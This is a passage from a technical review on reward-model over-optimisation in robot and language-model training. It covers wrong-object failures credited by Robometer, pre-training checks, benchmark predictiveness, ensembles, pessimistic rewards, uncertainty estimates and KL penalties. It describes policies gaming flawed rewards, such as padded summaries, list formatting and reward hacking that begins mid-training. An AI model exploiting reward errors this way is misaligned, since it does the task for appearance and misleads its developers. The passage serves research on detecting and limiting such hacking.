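A_W compares successes with wrong-object failures, A_N compares them with all other failures, and λ is the wrong-object share of failures. The starting policy produced 72 wrong-object failures and 352 others, so λ is 72/424, or 0.170. With A_N at 0.914, the formula gives

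0.170 × 0.539 + 0.830 × 0.914 = 0.850

Even if every wrong-object failure had outscored every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.759. With the other starting policy, successes outscored wrong-object failures in only 37% of pairs across 20,992 rollouts from before, during and after training, yet the overall AUROC was 0.813.

The overall AUROC also depends on which policy generates the rollouts. After training on Robometer, wrong-object failures made up about 34% of all failures. If its two component AUROCs had stayed the same, the overall AUROC would have fallen to about 0.785 without any change in the reward model.

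Robometer's score depends on the kind of task but hardly at all on which drawer the instruction names. When the researchers rescored the same videos under "pick up the cup", the scores fell almost to zero. Under "open the top drawer", videos in which the robot had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, compared with 0.60 for those in which it had pulled the top one.

The mean scores explain why success rose anyway. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-object failures 0.61 and all rollouts 0.32, so the other failures averaged about 0.18. Weak optimisation makes any outcome that scores above the mean more common, as the exponential tilt derived in an earlier section shows. Successes and wrong-object failures both score above the mean, so both displace the low-scoring attempts in which the robot achieves little.

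### Checking the starting policy's rollouts

Shapira and colleagues used the same condition to explain sycophancy. *CriticHack* turns it into a check that a developer can run before training:

1. Run the starting policy once on the evaluation seeds.
2. Label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every rollout with the candidate reward.
4. Flag the reward if wrong-object failures have a higher mean score than the rollouts they compete with.

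Competing rollouts are those that a wrong-object failure could replace. In the drawer task, these are all the rollouts. In the other task, the robot has to stack a bright red cube on a block and ignore a decoy cube. The starting policy chooses a cube largely by its position, so stacking the decoy mostly replaces stacking the target. Decoy stacks should therefore be compared with successful stacks.

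Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube in one of the two positions, whichever cube that was. The researchers predicted that training would favour the decoy only when it was in that position. The table shows all nine predictions, with asterisks on the two made after training. The last column gives the percentage-point change in wrong-object failures relative to training on the true reward.

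| Task and reward | Mean score, wrong-object | Mean score, competing rollouts | Predicted to grow? | Wrong-object rate | Compared with true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drawer, Robometer* | 0.61 | 0.32 | Yes | 14% → 25% | +9.2 |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Yes | 14% → 26% | +9.7 |
| Drawer, Robometer's recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Yes | 14% → 25% | +9.2 |
| Drawer, other starting policy, Robometer* | 0.70 | 0.34 | Yes | 17% → 20% | +5.3 |
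| Drawer, repaired Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | No | 14% → 16% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, decoy in favoured position | 0.67 | 0.55 | Yes | 20% → 69% | +68.8 |
| Stacking, target in favoured position | 0.52 | 0.73 | No | 18% → 0% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, near-red and blue decoys together | 0.45 | 0.67 | No | 18% → 0% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, repaired Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | No | 20% → 0% | 0.0 |

All nine predictions held, but four of them use the same starting policy on the same drawer task, so they are not nine independent tests. The predictions also depend on choosing the right comparison. Comparing wrong-object stacks with all rollouts would have raised two false alarms, and comparing wrong-object failures with successes in the drawer task would have missed the first case in the table. The researchers set the rule for each stacking arrangement before training, so they didn't fit it to the results, but a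 developer with a new task would have to work out which behaviours replace which.

The check predicts the direction of a reward's effect, but the size of the score gap is a poor guide to the size of the effect across different rewards. The recipe had a gap of 0.07 and did as much harm as Robometer, which had a gap of 0.29. To estimate effect sizes, the researchers reweighted the starting rollouts until their mean reward had risen as much as it did in training. For Robometer, this predicted rises of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-object failures, and the measured rises over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2. For a reward from a classifier trained to recognise success, it predicted a 33-point rise in success, but the measured rise was 16 points. Reweighting can only change how often the starting policy's existing behaviours appear, and it requires the reward gain from training, which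 is unknown until training ends.

The researchers tested the theory more closely with a simpler policy. They froze the network and trained only the choice among 24 fixed noise inputs, each of which produces a different pattern of movement. Across 26 settings, the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.89 for wrong-object failures and 0.79 for successes. Some runs reached full over-optimisation. In one, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, while successes fell from 12 to 4.

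The check needs only 120 to 512 rollouts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. But someone has to name the failure type in advance and label it, using simulator state or by watching videos. The failure also has to occur in the rollouts, and one that the starting policy produces once in a thousand attempts would be absent from 512 rollouts about 60% of the time. On the real arm, Robometer gave wrong-object failures a mean score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 over all trials. That difference would trigger the flag, but only ten of the 120 trials were wrong-object failures.

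The evidence covers two simulated tasks and one robot, which the researchers tested only on the drawer.

### Putting the other objects back

The fault arises because a robot earns credit for moving an object that the instruction doesn't name, so the repair removes that movement from the video. After each simulated attempt, the researchers restored the recorded state for each of the eight frames that Robometer takes as input, returned every unnamed object to its initial position and rendered the frames again. They then scored the new frames with the unchanged Robometer. In the re-rendered video of a wrong-object failure, the robot's arm moves but the upper drawer stays where it started.

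The repair needs no outcome labels and no retraining of the reward model. In the drawer task, training on the re-rendered reward raised policies' success by 14.1 points, about as much as training on the simulator's own reward. Wrong-object failures rose by 1.9 points, which is within the margin of error. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had favoured the decoy, success rose from 19% to 82% and no wrong-object stacks remained. On the real arm, policies trained on the repaired reward had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on the original Robometer, and success rates were about the same.

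Two controls support the explanation. Rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not remove the fault. Giving no reward whenever an unnamed object moved more than 1 mm reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512. Nearly all successful attempts nudge another drawer, so this rule also withheld reward from successful attempts.

The repair hides side effects but doesn't discourage them, so a robot that opens the middle drawer and also pulls out the upper one still gets full credit. The method also needs a simulator that can reset individual objects, and it would work badly for an instruction such as "clear the table", where the unnamed objects are supposed to move.

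### Forecasts for language models

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. It compares how common a behaviour is before reinforcement learning with its advantage under the reward, using the replicator equation from population genetics. In its standard form, the equation says that a type's share changes at the rate

dp/dt = c · p · (type's mean score − population's mean score)

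The constant c sets the speed of learning, and the report's developers fitted it to a single run. Across 318 post-training runs, prevalence and advantage together predicted the final behaviour better than prevalence alone. The developers used the forecasts to design filters and reward changes that suppressed habits such as unnecessary formatting.

The timing of a failure is harder to forecast. *SimHack* (2026) shows that the same starting policy can begin reward hacking at very different times depending on the order of the prompts, the learning rate or the number of rollouts. A policy that rarely exploits the reward at first may also find an exploit during training and quickly come to use it more often. A reward can therefore pass a check on the starting rollouts and still fail later.

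*PoEM* (2026) combines policies already trained on other rewards to approximate the policy that training on a new reward would produce. The approximation is reliable only if the existing policies cover the direction in which the new reward would push. The paper doesn't test whether the method predicts rare, unintended failures, which are the ones a developer would most want to see.

For best-of-n, a developer can estimate the effect of selection directly. *Whether or Where?* (2026) uses a labelled audit set to estimate E(u), the average true value of responses at score rank u, where 0 is the lowest rank and 1 the highest. With the best-of-n density from an earlier section, the expected true value of the chosen response is

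∫ E(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ du, from 0 to 1

For example, suppose responses below the 90th percentile of score are correct 40% of the time, those from the 90th to the 99th percentile 70% of the time, and the top 1% only 20% of the time. One random response is then correct about 43% of the time, the highest-scoring of 20 about 57%, and the highest-scoring of 100 about 38%. From the audit, the developer would know to stop well before 100. But an audit set of 1,000 random responses contains only ten from the top 1%, so the estimate is least reliable for the responses that heavy selection picks most often.

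### Benchmark scores as predictors

Most developers of language models rely on a simpler test, a fixed benchmark of good and bad responses. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2025) describes a full training run as the best test of a reward model but too expensive to use routinely. A benchmark is useful to the extent that it predicts the result of that run.

A reward model's benchmark score can be a good predictor of how well it performs in best-of-n sampling. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a test of 1,865 prompts covering areas such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In most areas, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four. They also had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 responses on seven other sets of tasks. The correlation between benchmark score and average performance on those tasks was 0.87.

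The results were different with reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, against 17 of the reward models using a common algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The model's average task score was 54.1 before training.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 task score | Task score after PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nine built on Tulu | 50–69 | 48–54 | 59.5–60.7 |
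| Three built on Tulu, deliberately mistrained | 6–42 | 21–50 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two built on Tulu, trained on different prompts | 66–67 | 49–50 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama | 69–73 | 55–56 | 54.5–56.4 |

The benchmark could identify very bad reward models, but among the decent ones built on Tulu, a score of 50 or 69 made no difference. The highest-scoring models, built on Llama, worked best for best-of-16 but barely improved the policy in training. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy, and that developers should copy the recipe of a high-scoring model instead of using the model. They also found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model, though they didn't show that this causes the difference.

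Each PPO figure comes from the best checkpoint of several runs. The table would not show a decline after that checkpoint, so it gives little information about how badly PPO over-optimises each reward model.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, examined that question for 14 reward models on mathematics problems. They fitted curves to the proxy reward g and the true reward f as best-of-n selection increased to n = 1,024, and measured

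γ = ∫|f − g| / ∫f

If the curves are 0.2 apart on average and the true reward averages 0.5, γ is 0.4. Because γ counts any gap between the curves, it can be large even if the true reward never falls.

They then compared γ with scores from 16 benchmark designs. With one policy, scores from a design that compared human-written solutions with wrong ones from an unaligned GPT-4 explained 3% of the variation in γ. Scores from a design that required each of three correct answers to outscore each of three wrong ones, all from a variety of models, explained 94%. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could do well on the first design by preferring short answers.

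The benchmark design that correlated best with γ was not the best predictor of PPO results. The share of correct-wrong pairs that a reward model put in the right order predicted those results better than the all-or-nothing rule did. The all-or-nothing rule suits best-of-n because a single overrated answer can be the one selected. Kim and colleagues therefore advise against building a benchmark simply to maximise its correlation with γ.

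*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou et al., 2024) reports a more controlled experiment, in which ten reward models were trained on data with different shares of the labels flipped. Each model served in turn as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies. Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the outcome of best-of-n and 0.61 with that of PPO, and reward models of similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. Rewording the test prompts weakened the correlation for PPO. Flipped labels are random errors, so accuracy may be less useful than these results suggest when a reward model makes a consistent error, such as crediting the wrong drawer.

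Even for best-of-n, an accurate-looking reward model can be worse than no reward model. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) tested 14 scorers, one of which used only response length, on five sets of questions from Frick and colleagues' benchmark, with 32 sampled answers per question. In 30 of the 70 combinations of scorer and question set, choosing the highest-scoring answer did worse than always taking the answer at the same position in the sample, such as the seventh. This baseline used whichever position turned out best, so it is somewhat harder to beat than a random pick.

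### Training a fresh policy on the finished reward

When developers keep retraining a reward model on the policy's latest attempts, the policy may do well because the updates keep correcting it, even if a new policy couldn't learn the task from the final reward model alone. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* by freezing the learned reward, training a new policy on it from random initial parameters, and measuring that policy with the true reward.

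The experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with comparisons generated from the true reward. The original policy trained for a short or long time between rounds of comparisons, for a total of one million to eight million steps. With the same number of comparisons, longer training made the original policy better but the fresh policies worse.

The likely reason is that, with long training, nearly all the comparisons involved good running, so the reward model learned little about the clumsy movements that a new policy starts with. McKinney and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and they didn't find the same effect of longer training in a small grid world. The fault itself was easier to see there, though. The agent earned true reward for staying in one of two connected rooms, and the original policy rarely visited the other. Some learned rewards mistakenly gave high scores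 to places in that other room, and new policies went there and earned almost no true reward.

Retraining can expose faults that no fixed set of responses contains, because the new policy finds them during training. However, it requires a full training run, and either a true reward or people to judge the result. These experiments used very simple environments, and a reward that fails to train a beginner may still be good enough to improve a policy that is already competent. The choice of outcome measure also matters. In the drawer task, Robometer would have passed if fresh training runs had been judged only on success.

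## Ensembles and pessimistic rewards

The tests in the previous section need labelled rollouts or a finished training run. Developers can try to catch errors without either by using an ensemble, a set of reward models whose scores they combine. They train the models on the same data, often changing only the random starting parameters and the order of the examples. Separately trained models should give a response similar scores when the data determine how good it is, and different scores when the data leave this open. A pessimistic reward lowers the score wherever the models disagree, so the policy gains little from responses that only some of them score too highly.

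*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) states the assumption behind such methods, which is that the expected size of the reward error has an upper limit that rises with disagreement. If this holds, close agreement means a small expected error.

### Three ways to combine five scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining the scores R₁ to Rₖ that k reward models give to one response:

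Mean: (1/k) Σ Rᵢ

Minimum: the lowest of R₁, …, Rₖ

Variance rule: mean − λ · variance

The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and λ sets how much disagreement between the models lowers the reward. The mean isn't pessimistic, because one model that badly overrates a response raises the average. The minimum prevents this as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the response.

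In this example, five models score three responses. All the numbers are invented.

| Response | Five scores | True value | Mean | Minimum | Variance rule, λ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: scored correctly | 2.4, 2.5, 2.6, 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.50 | 2.40 | 2.50 |
| B: overrated by one model | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 6.0 | 2.0 | 2.80 | 1.90 | 1.52 |
| C: overrated by all five | 6.0, 6.0, 6.0, 6.0, 6.0 | 2.0 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

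If the choice is between A and B, the mean picks B and the two pessimistic rules pick A. The variance of B's scores is 2.56, so the variance rule needs λ to be at least about 0.12 to pick A. If C is available, every rule picks it. All five models score C at 6.0, so its variance is zero and its minimum equals its mean, and neither pessimistic rule lowers its reward. The rules can't distinguish an excellent response from one that all five models overrate because of a shared error.

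The scores also need a common zero point. A preference model can add any constant to all its scores for a prompt without changing its predictions. If one model's scores for a prompt are all ten points below the others', the minimum always comes from that model and the other four have no influence. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, dealt with this by adding a small term to training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

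### A test with noisy labels

Coste and colleagues ran the first systematic test of ensembles against over-optimisation in language models. They followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. Each ensemble had five small proxy reward models, trained on the same 46,000 comparisons with the same settings but different random seeds. In one version, they flipped 25% of the labels to approximate how often human annotators disagree.

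Under best-of-n, neither pessimistic rule showed any over-optimisation, even at 12,500 samples. Taking the mean still led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy. All three rules ended with higher gold scores than single reward models, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. These figures compare the methods at the largest n, where over-optimisation has lowered the single-model scores most, so a developer who used a smaller n would probably gain less from an ensemble.

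Over-optimisation was harder to eliminate in reinforcement learning. With PPO, the pessimistic rules reduced it but didn't eliminate it until Coste and colleagues added a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01, which didn't noticeably reduce performance. With noisy labels, a single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, twenty times the ensemble's, and the policy ended up significantly worse.

Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the five models disagreed about the policy's responses. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on the mean, but only about 20% when it trained on the variance rule. This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, because the policy trained on the mean moved towards responses that only some of the models overrated. Ensembles of four and five models performed about equally well in most cases, but ensembles of three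 were noticeably worse.

The set-up probably favours ensembles, because random label flips contain no consistent mistake for the models to learn. Human comparisons can contain biases that every model learns.

### Errors that every model learns

Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and also varied how much the models differed. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also determined the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. They combined these into two kinds of five-model ensemble. The members of a pretrain ensemble each come from a different pretraining run, while those of a fine-tune ensemble all come from the same run.

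The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. On summaries of Reddit posts, the largest averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two models from different pretraining runs chose different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time. When a model chose a response, other models from the same pretraining run scored it higher than models from different runs did. This suggests that some errors come from pretraining and that fine-tune ensembles share them.

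With best-of-n on the Reddit task, the chosen summaries beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with a fine-tune ensemble and 90% with a pretrain ensemble. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons. In reinforcement learning, this judge's scores eventually fell for many single models and fine-tune ensembles, but for pretrain ensembles they fell only at the smallest size. There was more decline when the judge was PaLM 2, a language model that had not trained on those comparisons, so a judge trained on the same data as the reward models can evidently share their errors.

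The combining rule mattered less than it had for Coste and colleagues. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum did worse overall. One possible reason is that the flipped labels in the earlier study made the models disagree more, which made the pessimistic rules more useful.

Some habits grew stronger under every ensemble. Policies trained for helpfulness wrote about half their answers as lists, although only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the human data had that format. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and contained twice as much text copied from the original. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which reduced the opportunities for error.

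Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses but underestimate it far from the training data. In the human comparisons, preferred summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones. All five models can learn that trend and extend it to summaries twice as long as any reasonable one. Response C in the table is an example.

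*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes the same limit in theory. As an ensemble grows, independent errors cancel and the policy converges to the optimal policy for the models' average reward. If the models share a bias, the average has it too, and adding more models only brings the policy closer to the optimal policy for that biased reward.

### One formula for the three rules

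The minimum and the variance rule began as heuristics, with little to say which a developer should use or how large λ should be. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one expression. They treat the reward r as uncertain, with a probability distribution p. For an ensemble of five, each model's score has probability one fifth. An imaginary adversary may shift probability towards the low scores, but has to pay for the shift in KL divergence. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach by choosing a new distribution Q:

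minimum over Q of E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p)

The best choice for the adversary reweights each score by exp(−r/β). This is the exponential tilt from an earlier section with its sign reversed. Putting it back into the expression gives

pessimistic reward = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

When β is very large, any shift is too expensive and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero, shifts become free, the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest score, and the formula gives the minimum. In between, it can be expanded as

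mean − variance/(2β) + further terms

The further terms vanish if the scores follow a normal distribution. The variance rule is then exact, with λ = 1/(2β).

Response B's scores are far from normally distributed, because four are close to 2 and one is 6. The table compares the exact formula with the variance rule for that response.

| β | Exact formula | Variance rule, λ = 1/(2β) |
| --- | --- | --- |
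| 10 | 2.68 | 2.67 |
| 1 | 2.22 | 1.52 |
| 0.1 | 2.00 | −10.02 |

At β = 1, the variance rule already gives B less than 1.9, the lowest of the five models' scores. The variance increases with unusually high scores as well as unusually low ones, whereas the exact formula depends mainly on low scores. Neither helps with response C, which gets 6.0 from both at every β.

Uncertainty alone doesn't imply pessimism. Hahami and colleagues show that a standard Bayesian treatment gives a reward of β log E[exp(r/β)], which raises uncertain scores. At β = 1, B's reward would be 4.46. The argument for pessimism is that training pushes a policy towards outputs whose rewards are overestimated.

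Hahami and colleagues report no experiments. For simplicity, they set β equal to the weight on the policy's KL penalty, which removes the need to tune λ, but they note that β and this weight serve different purposes and don't have to match. Small ensembles also give imprecise variance estimates. With five models and normally distributed scores, the estimate is typically off by about 71%, and deriving λ carefully doesn't correct this error.

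### What correlated models add

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much shared error reduces the value of extra models. Suppose J evaluators make errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between them. The error in their mean score then has variance

σ² · [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

The average of J evaluators whose errors have pairwise correlation ρ has the same variance as the average of J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent evaluators. At a correlation of 0.5, five evaluators are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and adding more never raises that number above two.

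In an audit of real reward models, Afrin and Shihab found that four models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. By the formula, that implies an average correlation of about 0.56 between their errors. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones. The four may be equivalent to somewhat more than 1.5, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned judge, and any mistake by that judge looks like an error shared by all four models.

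Their analysis also shows what disagreement can't measure. Split each evaluator's error into a part c that all of them share and a part u that is its own, with the parts independent of one another. Then

variance of the mean score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J

The second line does not include the shared part of the error, so a penalty on disagreement affects only the part that averaging already reduces.

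No calculation on the scores alone can detect an error that all the evaluators share. If a response's true value were higher by some amount and every evaluator's error were lower by the same amount, the scores would be the same. Detecting the error requires outside evidence, such as human labels or a test of the outcome.

Afrin and Shihab compared several rules for combining five reward models on 120 school mathematics problems. For each problem, the reward models chose among 32 answers from a small language model. The mean chose a correct answer for 12 problems, the minimum and an uncertainty penalty for 13 each, and the best single model for 9. None of these differences from the mean was statistically reliable. However, the full ensemble picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the five single models did on average. The test had little power to separate the rules because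 the small model solved only 3% of the problems on a typical attempt, and for most problems none of its 32 answers was correct.

An ensemble can also consist of policies. In self-rewarding training, a policy answers a question many times and earns a reward whenever its answer matches the most common one. If 70% of the answers agree on the same wrong result and 20% are right, then 90% of the rewards are wrong, because the 70% are rewarded and the 20% are not. Training then makes the policy more confident in its mistake. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) instead pools the answers of several policies and uses disagreement between them to limit how much confident mistakes influence training. This method did 6.2% better than the best self-rewarding baseline and came within 3.6% of training on verified answers. It would still reward a mistake that most of the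 policies make.

### Estimating uncertainty from one model

Five reward models need about five times the memory and computation of one, and a developer with that budget could train a single larger model instead. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate uncertainty from one reward model's last layer. That layer represents a response as a list of numbers, e, and the score is a weighted sum of them. The model learns the weights from preference data alone, so a weight is poorly determined if few training responses depended on it. The uncertainty of a score is

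U = b · √(eᵀM⁻¹e), where M = cI + Σ eᵢeᵢᵀ

The sum runs over the training responses, I is the identity matrix, and b and c are constants. Suppose e has two entries, and the training data contains 100 responses with e = (1, 0) and one with e = (0, 1). With c = 1, U is 0.10b for a new response at (1, 0) and 0.71b for one at (0, 1), about seven times as much. The derivation assumes an infinitely wide network, so the formula is only a guide for real models.

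Zhang and colleagues tested the estimate, U, with a 13-billion-parameter gold model and a 7-billion-parameter proxy. As the policy trained, U rose along with the gap between proxy and gold scores. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter models, which together are about the size of the single proxy, followed the gap less closely. On Reddit summaries, this disagreement didn't rise steadily with the gap, even with five such models.

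They then used the estimate in training, with reward models fitted to human preferences. One method subtracts a penalty from each response's score. The other, AdvPO, finds the least favourable plausible weights for the policy's responses as a whole, which is less pessimistic than penalising each response separately. AdvPO also measures reward relative to reference responses, such as good human-written answers. The table shows how often GPT-4 and human labellers preferred the new method's responses and how often the alternative's; the rest were ties.

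| Comparison | Dialogue | Summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty from one model vs plain PPO | 33.5% to 27% | 50% to 30% |
| Penalty from one model vs penalty from three smaller models | 39.5% to 31% | 64% to 26% |
| AdvPO vs plain PPO | 31% to 20% | 75% to 18% |
| AdvPO vs PPO with reference responses | 35.5% to 25% | 55% to 39% |

AdvPO's gains are modest on dialogue and large on summaries. But when plain PPO also had the reference responses, AdvPO's lead on summaries shrank from 57 points to 16, so much of that lead seems to come from the references rather than pessimism.

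Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, leave the reward scores unchanged and make the KL penalty proportional to their variance. The policy is therefore penalised less for moving towards responses with reliable scores than towards those with doubtful ones. They trained 80 GPT-2 policies this way and 80 with an ordinary penalty, using ten reward models that differed only in their random seeds. With the ordinary penalty, 29% of policies ended up worse than the starting policy, compared with 5% with the variance-based penalty. The average reward didn't differ significantly between the two groups.

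Banerjee and colleagues also tried a version that needs only one judge. They asked a general language model for a range of scores and used the width of the range as the uncertainty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge of a 7-billion-parameter policy, the risk of ending up worse than the starting policy fell from 36% to 7%. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, it fell only from 48% to 41%. They took the midpoint of each range as the true reward, so they couldn't test whether a judge gives wider ranges when its scores are wrong.

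One advantage of the last-layer estimate over disagreement is that it measures how unfamiliar a response is, so it could flag a bloated summary that five models would all overrate. It does not protect against errors learned from the training data, because responses with those errors look familiar.

### Failures that look like successes

Robot reward models trained only on successful demonstrations are a hard case for this approach. In the earlier example of the dropped cup, the failed attempt ends with a score of 1.00 under the arm rule and 0.20 under the cup rule. If four models learned the arm rule and one learned the cup rule, the minimum would be 0.20, which is correct. The variance rule with λ = 0.5 would only lower the score from the mean of 0.84 to 0.79. Scores between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25, so a developer would need a much larger λ.

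If the arm is the easier cue, however, all five models may learn the arm rule and output 1.00, because changing the random seed doesn't change which cue is easier. No published experiment appears to have trained several reward models on the same success-only data and compared their scores on failures, but the indirect evidence suggests that shared errors are common.

Tian and colleagues tested three quite different reward models, yet all three overrated the attempt in which the lid hit the bowl. They disagreed about the spilled nuts, so taking the lowest score might have helped there. Each case is a single recording, but models of different designs should disagree more than five copies of one design.

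By a rough calculation, averaging the scores of Robometer and RoboReward-8B on the drawer task in *CriticHack* would give wrong-object failures a mean of 0.78, compared with 0.56 for all rollouts. Both models overrate this failure, so any weighted average of their scores would too, and the check in the previous section predicts that training on it would still make the failure more common. The effect of the minimum or the variance rule can't be calculated from these averages because it depends on the scores of individual rollouts.

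*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 vision-language models on 2,197 recorded robot attempts from 14 public sources. The best model had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, averaging its accuracy on successes and on failures. On assembly tasks, where success depends on whether parts make contact, no model exceeded 0.60. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models' reasoning was systematically biased towards judging the attempt a success. Averaging several models' judgements doesn't cancel errors in the same direction, although two of the specialised failure detectors had the opposite bias and labelled almost every attempt a failure.

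Navasardyan and colleagues found that changing the models helped little, whereas cropping the video to the region that decides the outcome raised the best model's accuracy by a little over two percentage points. If the deciding detail is too small for any of the models to detect, combining their outputs can't recover it.

A single model's uncertainty has also performed poorly as a failure detector. In *Robometer*'s comparison, a token-uncertainty baseline raised no false alarms on successful attempts but missed most failures.

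Even when the models disagree, pessimism corrects an insensitive reward only if they disagree more about failures than about successes. If successes and failures have the same mean score, the variance rule separates them by λ times the difference between their variances. If the variances are also equal, every score drops by the same amount and the policy's advantages don't change. Lower scores for failures are therefore not enough, as Xu and colleagues found on LIBERO-10. The penalty could even be larger for a success than for a failure. A robot that slips, recovers and finishes the task looks unlike any clean demonstration, so the models may disagree about it more than about a failure that closely resembles a clean demonstration.

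## Limiting how far the policy can exploit the reward

An ensemble can't correct an error that all its models share. Other methods leave the reward model's errors in place and limit how much the policy can gain from them. Nearly all of these methods have a setting for how strict the limit is, and choosing it well requires some measure of true performance.

### The KL penalty, token by token

Language-model training usually charges the KL penalty for each token:

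1. Keep a frozen copy of the starting policy.
2. Let the current policy write a response.
3. For each token, subtract β · log(π/π₀), where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the current and starting policies gave it.
4. Add the reward model's score at the last token, then update the policy on these rewards.

If the starting policy gave a token a probability of 0.1 and the current policy gives it 0.4, the natural logarithm of the ratio is 1.39. At β = 0.1, the penalty for that token reduces the reward by 0.14 points.

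Some developers set a target KL divergence instead of a fixed penalty weight β. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024), the weight rises when the KL divergence exceeds the target and falls otherwise. The developer still has to choose the target, which is no easier to know in advance than the right β.

The right penalty strength depends on how faulty the reward is. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. When a program checked the answers, a 0.5-billion-parameter policy reached 52.1% accuracy without a penalty and 44.2% with one. When a language model judged the answers, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without a penalty but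 rose to 55.5% with one. Several recent projects have dropped the penalty for tasks that a program can check.

A penalty that is too weak gives no protection. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) reports a summarisation experiment in which the gold reward collapsed at β = 0.001. Even a strong penalty may fail if the reward has heavy-tailed errors. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty only stopped the policy earlier on the same curve.

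### Deciding when to stop

Early stopping needs no change to the reward. The developer saves the policy at intervals, has people rate a sample of each version's responses, and returns to the best version once ratings decline. Moskovitz and colleagues call this "simple, yet expensive". Small samples make the decline hard to detect. If a version wins 60% of 200 comparisons, the standard error of its win rate is about 3.5 percentage points, so a five-point drop in the next version could easily be chance.

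The ratings must also cover the fault that training encourages, such as the wrong-object failures in *CriticHack*.

Moskovitz and colleagues tried to use the stopping point as a target for the reward. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, using one reward for word overlap with a reference reply and another for matching its intent. They used other measures of text quality in place of the true reward. For each reward, they found the value beyond which quality declined, which they call the proxy point. When they used both rewards together, the best pair of values differed from the two proxy points found separately, so developers can't find a limit for each reward on its own and then combine them.

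One method adjusts the weight on each reward during training, raising it when the reward is below its proxy point and lowering it when the reward is above that point. Finding these points still requires repeated measurements of true performance, either over several training runs or during one.

Holding the proxy reward steady doesn't necessarily stop the policy from changing, because many different policies can have the same average score. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this method in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* and found that the gold reward kept changing while the proxy reward stayed near its limit.

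### Staying within the reward model's data

A KL penalty charges for every move away from the starting policy, including moves towards responses that the reward model scores well. Dai and colleagues instead penalise only behaviour that is absent from the reward model's training data. They add a second output to the reward model that predicts the next token in those data. If b(a | s) is the predicted probability of token a after text s, the value used in training is

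Q(s, a) = the usual estimate of future reward, if b(a | s) > 0

Q(s, a) = the lowest possible value, otherwise

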